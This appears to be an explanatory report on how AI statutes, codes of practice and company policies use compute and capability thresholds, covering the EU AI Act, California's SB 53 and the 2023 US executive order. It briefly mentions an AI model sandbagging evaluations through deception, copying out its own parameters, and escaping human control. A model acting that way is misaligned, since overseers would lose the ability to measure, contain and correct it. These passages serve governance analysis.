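# Single thresholds and tiered obligations in AI statutes and codes of practice

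## How AI laws decide whom they cover

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence generally bind only some of the companies that build or use it. Legislatures identify those companies by setting a threshold, which is the value of some quantity, such as the amount of computation used to develop a model, above which legal duties begin. A law has a single threshold if one value triggers a whole set of duties, and tiered obligations if the duties increase in steps across two or more thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 both contain thresholds, as do newer laws in other US states and several bills in Congress.

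### Training compute and general-purpose models

Lawmakers have used training compute more than any other quantity. A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and developers train it by feeding it data while a computer adjusts those numbers little by little. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers held in a computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the FLOP. This total is different from FLOP per second, which chip makers use to quote speed.

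Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of the Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the period. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 1,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. The threshold in SB 53 is 10^26 FLOP, as it was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. That is ten times as much compute, so reaching it in a year would take 10,000 chips. In practice both thresholds would take more chips, because chips in a real training run sit idle much of the time until data reaches them. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about twenty months.

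Counting training compute is complicated because developers keep training a model after the main run, called pre-training, by fine-tuning it on selected examples and rewarding it for good answers. A recital in the EU Act counts all such work before release towards the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 per cent and that other companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Yet they also report that post-training work can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more compute would, which weakens the case for leaving it out. The 1 per cent figure is probably out of date, too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of training, was on hold pending safety checks, and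 a run that a company plans and pauses separately is unlikely to be negligible.

Compute thresholds apply to general-purpose AI models, the EU Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The term covers a model that can write code, translate and answer questions about chemistry, but not a program that only reads X-rays. Researchers often call these models foundation models, because developers build many products on top of one, and call the most advanced ones frontier models. Heim and Koessler treat the parameters and source code as the model and everything else, such as the chat window and the connections to other software, as the system, though they found no agreed boundary between the two.

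### Statutes, codes and company policies

Thresholds appear in documents with different legal force. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, binds every company that fits its definitions, and a public authority can penalise violations. An executive order comes from the US president alone, and a later president can revoke it. A code of practice describes a way to comply with a statute. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but those that decline must still meet the AI Act's requirements another way.

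A company policy is written by the developer itself, which can change it at any time. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the policy as voluntary and has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" with specific numbers, but Anthropic uses the words in their plain meaning in the policy and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. This separation is hard to maintain fully when a statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, as SB 53 does.

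### Three choices in drafting a threshold

An AI law that uses thresholds has to specify what to measure, how many thresholds to set, and what happens to a company that crosses one. Public debate about "the threshold" tends to treat these as a single choice, although a legislature can change any one of them without changing the others.

Besides compute, a law can base its coverage on a model's capabilities, the developer's revenue or spending on training, or the purpose for which a customer uses the product. It can also combine measures. Adding revenue as a second test exempts a small laboratory that has trained one large model, and Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with the number of users to cover the most widely used models.

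Older industries offer the clearest examples of single and double thresholds. US aviation guidance has one threshold for the worst failures, under which the probability of a fault that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator has two. It considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, under a principle that many industries share, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives both examples. The second threshold creates a middle zone in which a risk is neither ruled out nor simply accepted, but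 somebody has to judge what "grossly" means, and critics have complained that the principle is vague.

Laws also differ in what they require once a company crosses a threshold. The company may have to file a report, assess its model's risks, let in an outside auditor, or stop. The US order and the EU Act each set a single threshold for training compute, but they differ more in the obligations they attach to it than in where they set it. The US order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government of their training plans, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and hand over the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). These were mostly demands for information. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and a provider above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and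 reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

### Coverage tiers, use tiers and safety levels

Tiered AI laws and policies sort different things. A coverage tier is a class of developers or models with its own duties. Under SB 53, for instance, a "large frontier developer" has obligations that a smaller frontier developer does not. A use tier is a class of applications. Software that screens job applicants counts as "high-risk" under the EU Act, regardless of how much compute went into the model behind it. Graduated safety levels are tiers that a developer sets for its own models, matching each level of capability with the safeguards it requires. OpenAI, for example, withholds a model rated "High" until protections are in place. A single company can be subject to all three kinds of tier at once, and a high tier in one scheme does not imply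 a high tier in another.

The developers' own levels have changed a good deal. Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, and they remained the core of its scheme through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Each level was a set of technical and operational safeguards, and the company committed not to train or release a dangerously capable model without the required set. A rewrite in February 2026 removed most of that structure. In the current version, 3.4, the levels label only the safeguards that Anthropic already maintains. For future models, Anthropic found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. OpenAI kept its levels but cut them to two in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm,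 and Critical capability as capability that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. The company gave its first Critical rating on 1 September 2026, to a model whose hacking abilities it describes in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that it would revise the framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, calls its levels Critical Capability Levels. Each marks an ability that could contribute to severe harm if the company added no further safeguards.

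### Compute, capability and risk

Thresholds based on training compute, capability and risk are different instruments. According to Koessler and colleagues, more compute tends to produce a more capable model, which tends to raise the risk of serious harm. Both relationships are loose. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

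Compute is the easiest criterion to measure but the least directly tied to harm. A company can estimate it before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a compute threshold as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide whether a company may release one. Heim and Koessler accept some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

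Capability thresholds describe something a model can do, and Koessler and colleagues argue that they should be the main trigger for extra safeguards. One example is OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model crosses it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also crosses it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. This threshold is much closer to what people worry about than a count of operations is, but someone has to interpret words like "many". OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it took until 1 September to conclude that it had, longer than it would take to count operations.

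Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been even harder to apply. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, a gain of roughly 81-fold. Anthropic must observe or expect such a jump, and automation must plausibly account for much of it. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, it had already said that the assessments needed to rule out crossing an earlier version of the threshold were more subjective than it would like.

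By November the evaluators and the company had reached different conclusions. METR's outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Four days later Anthropic released a new model that it judged, with some uncertainty, did not meet the research threshold. The next day, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. A law that attached duties to this threshold would still have to specify which of the two counts, and from what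 date.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly instead of relying on proxies. It might provide, for example, that access to a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the right measure in principle. It puts different dangers in the same units, which keeps a company from accidentally being strict about biological weapons and lax about hacking. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing its results, that whatever it found is acceptable. However, estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a hard limit gives a company a reason to produce low ones.

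Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise that starts with someone deciding how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then trace the paths by which a model could cause the harm being considered and identify the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That capability becomes the working threshold, along with the safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. Decision-makers should still consider the risk estimate, but should not rely on it alone. The procedure is sensible, but the first step is the hardest, because whoever sets the limit decides on behalf of the people who will bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for that role.

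Developers adopted tiered rules before legislatures did, and they know their models best, but a developer acting alone has limited room to be strict. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It declines to commit to the stricter measures unilaterally because, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is good enough. A statutory threshold set in FLOP determines only which models to examine, leaving open whether one threshold is enough and who should set any tiers above it.

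## The 2023 US executive order and the choice of training compute

President Biden's October 2023 order introduced the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI. Section 4.2 of the order set several thresholds for different parties, the best known of which is 10^26 operations.

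### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order defined these models mainly by what they could do. They had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A company could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards to the product it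 released.

A developer cannot easily apply such a definition to a model it has not yet trained. The order left Commerce to turn the definition into measurable technical conditions and update them regularly. Until Commerce set those conditions, the following interim values applied.

| What the order measured | Interim threshold | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Training of any model | More than 10^26 operations | The developer |
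| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The developer |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquired, built or held it |
| Training by a foreign customer of a US cloud company | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the kind above | The cloud company |

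The order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which are strings of letters that stand for DNA or proteins. That threshold was 10^23 operations, one thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. At full speed, 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips would need less than four days to reach the lower threshold and about ten years to reach the general one.

The cluster threshold measured speed, so it applied to hardware whether or not anyone had trained a large model on it. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would pass 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The rule for foreign customers combined both measures. Its legal basis was different, as it relied on a standing national emergency over cyberattacks. Commerce also had to write regulations before any cloud company had to report.

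The order had a single threshold for developers, with a value that depended on the training data, and separate thresholds for the owners of hardware and the companies that rent it out. These thresholds did not create tiered obligations. The developer of a biology model above 10^23 had to submit the same reports as the developer of a general model above 10^26, and going far beyond either number added no further requirements.

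Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's parameters and how they guarded them. They had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. Cluster owners only had to disclose the existence, location and total computing power of their clusters.

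Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release. Heim and Koessler point out that it also did not require companies to red-team or secure their models. But it did press them to do both, since a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

### Commerce's proposal and the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would have emailed the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

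The bureau kept the general threshold at 10^26 operations but raised the networking-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data centre, so a cluster spread over several sites could count. It left biology models to a separate survey. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and its definition of training included fine-tuning.

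The proposal required a company to notify the bureau of any sufficiently large training run without first deciding whether the model met the order's definition of dual-use, and questions about capability came afterwards. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, and that the paperwork would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

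The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was one of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It ended the instruction for Commerce to collect the reports, along with the interim thresholds. The document also required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. A separate order, Executive Order 14179, set out a new AI policy, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the proposed rules' fate as uncertain because officials were to review them for consistency with that policy. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could order similar reports without new legislation.

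Federal policy has since moved towards voluntary disclosure. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), a June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before public release and expressly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements.

### Why regulators chose compute

The order defined a dual-use model by its dangerous abilities, but set its interim thresholds in arithmetic operations. The main reason to accept compute as a stand-in for ability is a set of regularities called scaling laws. As developers increase training compute, along with data and parameters, a model's loss falls fairly predictably. Loss measures the model's error, such as how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage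 if someone misuses them or they malfunction.

Compute also has practical advantages. Heim and Koessler stress that a developer can estimate it before training. This matters most for security, because a thief can steal a model during training, before anyone has tested what it can do. Outsiders can also check compute, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives a rough count of operations.

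Evading the threshold by using less compute is unattractive because, with a given training method, it produces a weaker model. A developer could still try to hide some of the compute it uses, for instance by splitting the work among contractors. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions proposals to monitor runs somewhat below the threshold for this reason.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold keeps universities and small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in 2024, under optimistic assumptions and excluding staff and earlier experiments. This cost falls over time.

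The obvious alternative to using training compute is to test models for dangerous capabilities and regulate those that have them. Testing is closer to the real concern, but it works badly as a first step because it can only begin once there is a model to test. Results can also change with small differences in the wording of a question, and failing to find a capability does not prove that the model lacks it. Companies can choose tests that favor their models. A developer may also make a model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model may possibly do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging.

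Compute is still not a good measure of danger, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect. Heim and Koessler therefore call it a "very crude proxy" and would use it as a first filter, with test results determining which safeguards a developer needs. This fits the general principle that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. The EU's Digital Services Act follows that principle by requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks.

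*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise calls compute "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", but it also suggests that governments could set several compute thresholds, with different requirements according to the degree of risk. If the requirements at the higher thresholds include safeguards, governments would come close to using compute alone to decide which safeguards to require, and the article says they should not do that.

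The order stayed within the limit. Crossing 10^26 led to disclosure, and the government would have needed some other legal basis to demand more.

### How well compute tracks risk

The most developed criticism came from Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to be useful.

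Part of the evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques applied after training.

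This shows convincingly that a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year, which Heim and Koessler accept. It is weaker evidence against using compute to compare models of the same date. A model's parameter count does not determine its training compute, since a developer can use a great deal of compute to train a small model on a lot of data, and many of the large models that were outperformed were older or poorly trained. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A regulator looking for new dangers needs that pattern to hold only among the most capable models.

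Hooker also argues that nobody could have calculated that danger begins at 10^26 operations, because scaling laws forecast loss, while specific abilities often appear irregularly as models grow. Neither the order nor the EU Act justified its number. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, however, concludes from the same irregularity that the largest models deserve a closer look, since abilities can arrive without warning and nobody knows what those models can do. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

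The disagreement is about what the number represents. Hooker is right that 10^26 has no scientific support as an estimate of where serious risk starts. It makes more sense as a marker for models larger than any in use when the order appeared. At that time, 10^26 was roughly five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and Heim and Koessler read it as an attempt to cover only models beyond the existing frontier. That rationale holds only until ordinary models pass the threshold, so it depended on Commerce making the regular updates that the order called for.

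The criticism was strongest on biology. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already used about six times the 10^23 threshold, and Hooker saw no sign that it or other models near the threshold were more dangerous than their predecessors. Developers could also easily avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, which left them subject only to the general one. Heim and Koessler also have doubts, because specialised biological tools need around a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, which puts them within reach of many more laboratories, and their abilities depend more on the quality of the data. Few researchers have studied whether scaling laws hold for these tools. Since both sides were unsure, Commerce had good reason to separate biology from its main proposal.

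Hooker also complained that lawmakers had not said how to count training compute. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each input, and some products chain several models together. Developers also build on models that other companies have partly trained. Commerce's proposal answered a few simpler questions but left most of these open. They are problems for a company close to the threshold, though better drafting could fix many of them.

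Hooker objects that a compute threshold treats two models that used the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Using compute only to select models for further scrutiny partly answers this criticism, because both developers file reports, testing reveals the difference, and the safer model's developer loses little.

A compute filter does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because a regulator that relies on it never examines them. For example, a developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can produce comparable capabilities with much less compute, perhaps below any legal threshold. Techniques that use extra compute when the model answers questions have a similar effect. A compute filter can therefore give early warning of what the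 largest models make possible, but it cannot track the later models that need less compute to do the same.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year, directing scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 per cent of that year's models on an index of several risk measures. This would keep up with progress and cover models already in use. But it would lose one of the main advantages of compute, because a company would not know before training whether its model would fall in that group. That would depend on test results and on what its competitors released. The index would make more sense as a second way for regulators to identify models that the compute threshold misses.

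Some critics of compute thresholds accept them for the limited purpose they served in the order. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes them as adequate for getting the leading laboratories to talk to the government about their plans, but probably ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

A threshold chosen for reporting can later be used to impose heavier duties. Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also used 10^26 operations, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule required licences to export the parameters of the most advanced models. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

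## The EU presumption of systemic risk for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's compute threshold differs from the US order's in legal form as well as in level and consequences. A provider (a company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name) takes on the full set of duties if its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, unless it persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a provider whose model falls below the threshold.

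The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act therefore regulates systems by risk and models by capability, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

### Which models count as general-purpose

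The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, with no numerical threshold. But a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) gives models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as the typical case.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned that recital into a compute figure. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The usual rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17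 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 on the same data.

The draft guidelines set the figure at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it after concluding that the smallest models among its reference examples were academic and non-profit research projects, which it did not think the Act should cover.

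The 10^23 FLOP figure is only indicative. A chess program or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the definition because it generates neither language nor pictures. A speech transcription model trained with the same compute generates text but is also outside, because it can do only one job. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is covered. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

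### What each layer requires

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and its duties mostly concern documentation. The provider must keep technical documentation on training and testing, which the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) can request. It must also give usable information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

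Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security for models with systemic risk. Evaluation must include adversarial testing, and security must cover the hardware as well as the model. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission expects providers to assess and reduce such risks throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the main pre-training run. The Commission also considers theft of a model's parameters a reportable incident, whether a person or the model itself copies them out.

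The statute has no third layer of duties, so a model trained with 10^27 FLOP has the same duties as one trained with slightly more than 10^25, although the Commission expects the measures to be proportionate to the risk. Any finer distinctions come from the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers define systemic risk tiers for their own models.

### From the presumption to a decision

The legal test for the upper layer is a model's capabilities, not its training compute. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it applies automatically unless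 the affected party disproves it.

The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pre-training begins, and to submit the notification then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because any further training it does on the model adds to the total.

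Whether a model near the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk can depend on which compute is counted. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations used for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, the training of a separate reward model and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model. The distillation exclusion is hard to avoid, since almost any small model could otherwise have a very large total, but it allows developers to use distillation to stay below the threshold.

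A provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification. It must show that, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. The most direct way is to show that the model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as its architecture and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

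Safeguards do not help a provider rebut the presumption. The Commission reasons that a dangerous model with good protections still presents a risk that somebody has to keep managing, so it counts the protections towards compliance with Article 55 instead. The duties continue to apply until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments. Even then, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

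A model below the threshold is classed as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or cost of training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its performance on benchmarks, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. The annex also covers reach, meaning the number of registered users, and presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives reach and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks) as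 reasons why a smaller model might pose systemic risks.

A designated provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. After six months it can request a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can do so again every six months. The Commission can also designate a model above 10^25 FLOP that the provider failed to report. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified, and the provider may be fined.

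The definition covers some models that the notification procedure misses. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best models in the world has high-impact capabilities by definition, so Article 51 classifies it as a model with systemic risk. But the European Commission acknowledges that, until it adopts further criteria, only training compute above 10^25 FLOP or a sufficiently large modification of a model already in the class triggers a notification. The Commission would have to find the smaller model itself.

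Legal theorists distinguish rules, which fix in advance what counts, from standards, which leave it to later judgement. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive reasonably is a standard. The EU scheme is best described as two tiers of duties, separated by a rule that is backed by a standard. It has a single threshold only in the sense that the Act contains one compute figure. The standard changes over time because the European Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability. As the best models improve, a model just above 10^25 has a better case for leaving the class, even though the compute figure stays the same.

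In practice, the threshold mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to do the work. A provider whose model exceeds it must comply while contesting the presumption. If the model falls below it, the Commission must gather evidence and reach a decision before the systemic-risk obligations apply. A regulator with few staff will therefore tend to rely on the threshold much more often than on case-by-case designation.

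### Open-source models

The Act exempts providers of some openly released models from part of the lower tier of obligations. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because releasing a model does not reveal what data went into it.

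To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission reads these conditions strictly. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies to obtain separate permission once they exceed a certain number of users. The provider also cannot charge for access or host the model only on its own website alongside paid advertisements, but it can sell optional support.

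The exemption for openly released models ends when a model has systemic risk. Its main justification is that open release already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to achieve, and a second is that open release benefits research and competition. But transparency does little to reduce the risks that Article 55 covers. Publishing the parameters may help outsiders study a model, but it also lets them remove its safeguards, and the provider cannot recall downloaded copies.

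Crossing 10^25 therefore adds more duties for an open-source developer than for a closed one. The open-source developer has to take on the Article 53 documentation and the Article 55 duties at once, while a closed developer already has the documentation. The Act does not explain how an open-source developer could keep reducing risks "along the entire model's lifecycle" once the model is on other people's computers and the developer cannot control how they use it.

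### Companies that modify a model

Many companies fine-tune models that other companies trained, but the Act does not specify when they become providers of a new model. The European Commission therefore set another compute threshold. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is more than 10^25 FLOP.

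Developers often keep the original figure secret. If the company does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, it instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The duties under Article 53 then cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one automatically has it too, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

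The threshold is a fraction because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated the same work differently depending on the model's size. The Commission assumes that a modification of this scale will significantly change what the model can do and create risks that the original provider could not have foreseen.

Few companies that modify a model come close to using a third of the compute that went into training the original. At the draft stage, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification would bring a company into the systemic-risk class, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the final guidelines describe the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". The high threshold spares thousands of small businesses from becoming AI model providers by accident. But the share of compute used is a poor measure of how dangerous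 a modification is, because a modest amount of fine-tuning could strip out safeguards or teach a model about pathogens. The guidelines partly allow for this by calling the criterion indicative. A study in a collection from the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, proposes looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead.

### The negotiations of autumn 2023

The two layers emerged from a dispute over whether to regulate models at all. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and would have left the details to the Commission. The Parliament wanted the Act itself to impose requirements on foundation models before anyone built a product on them.

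In October 2023, negotiators explored a scheme with more classes. All foundation models would have had some transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have faced additional testing, and a further class would have covered general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. France, Germany and Italy then opposed statutory tiers for foundation models. In a joint paper in November, they argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself, and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

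On 28 November, the Council's Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a compromise, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The compromise kept two layers of binding duties but described them as "very limited" and let companies demonstrate compliance through codes of practice. The presidency also asked whether governments could accept exempting open-source models without systemic risk. Negotiators made several changes to this draft before reaching a final agreement in December.

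| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the presumption | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough for the upper layer, unless the provider rebuts it | One criterion for designation by the Commission |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act, which gives member states more involvement | Delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block |
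| Following an approved code | Creates a presumption of compliance | Helps to demonstrate compliance |

The draft had two numerical routes into the upper tier, and the final Act has one. Under the draft, a widely used model of modest size would have entered the tier automatically, but it now enters only if the Commission decides that it should. The Act dropped the October proposal's separate class for widely used systems, though the Commission can still take wide use into account. The final compute threshold is a tenth of the draft's, so it covers more models. The agreement also reserved model evaluation for the upper tier, which reduced the lower tier's obligations and widened the gap between the two.

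The duties are in the statute and the Commission can fine companies that ignore them, so the three governments did not get self-regulation. But the law leaves much of the detail to codes, and in that respect it is closer to their position than the Parliament's original text was.

### The threshold in December 2026

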